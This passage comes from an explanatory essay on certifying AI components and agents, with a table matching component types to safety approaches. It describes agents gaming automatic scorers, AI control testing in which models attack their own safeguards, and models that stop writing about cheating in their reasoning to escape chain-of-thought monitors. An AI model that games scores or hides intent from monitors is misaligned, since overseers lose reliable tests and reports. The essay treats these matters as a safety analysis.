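There is less evidence that the agents opposed human control in general. OpenAI's technical report found little sign that they tried to mislead human reviewers, as opposed to automatic scorers. But an agent that seeks only a high score is still a problem, because its test results will make it look safer than it is.

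Some of the proposed new methods are security methods that treat the component itself as a possible attacker. In AI control, which researchers at Redwood and elsewhere developed from 2023, engineers assume that a model may try to defeat its safeguards, and they test those safeguards by having a model attack them. A system that passes is safe against that model's attacks, but a more capable model may find others.

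At least one precaution has no counterpart in the older disciplines, where inspecting a wing for cracks doesn't make cracks in later wings harder to find. OpenAI's guidelines recommend that automatic scorers in training not see a model's reasoning, because monitors depend on models writing down what they are about to do. If developers penalise a model for what its reasoning contains, it may stop writing about cheating without stopping the cheating. OpenAI also measures how reliably its monitors can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, because this can change from one model to the next.

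The third school is therefore right that agents need extra methods, but most of those methods are adapted from existing ones. The July incident also shows what happens when a company neglects the existing methods.

### Which approach fits which component

*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) shows where the classical approach fits best. The team, from companies such as Airbus, Thales and Renault, considered only models that learn from labelled examples and finish training before use, and left out cybersecurity. These limits are reasonable for a first attempt at certifying a detector, but for an agent they would exclude the reinforcement learning that rewarded cheating and the attacks that followed.

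| Component | Approach that fits | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model with a few measured inputs, such as the helicopter weight estimator | Extended standards, with a hazard analysis of the whole aircraft | Rare large errors |
| Frozen perception model, such as a pedestrian detector | STPA to find the dangerous errors, and a safety case to justify the data and tests | Conditions that nobody thought to include |
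| Language model with one narrow task, such as reading invoices | The same, with security measures against hostile text | Plausible mistakes, and changes by the supplier |
| General agent with access to other software | All of these, with safeguards that would hold if the agent worked against them | Evidence about behaviour that tests can't reveal |

A model's row depends on how a company uses it as well as on how its developer made it. The same language model belongs in the third row if it can only copy three fields from an invoice, and in the fourth if it can also run programs and send messages. A company that cannot produce the evidence for the fourth row can remove the agent's internet access or its permission to make payments, then make a case for the more limited system.
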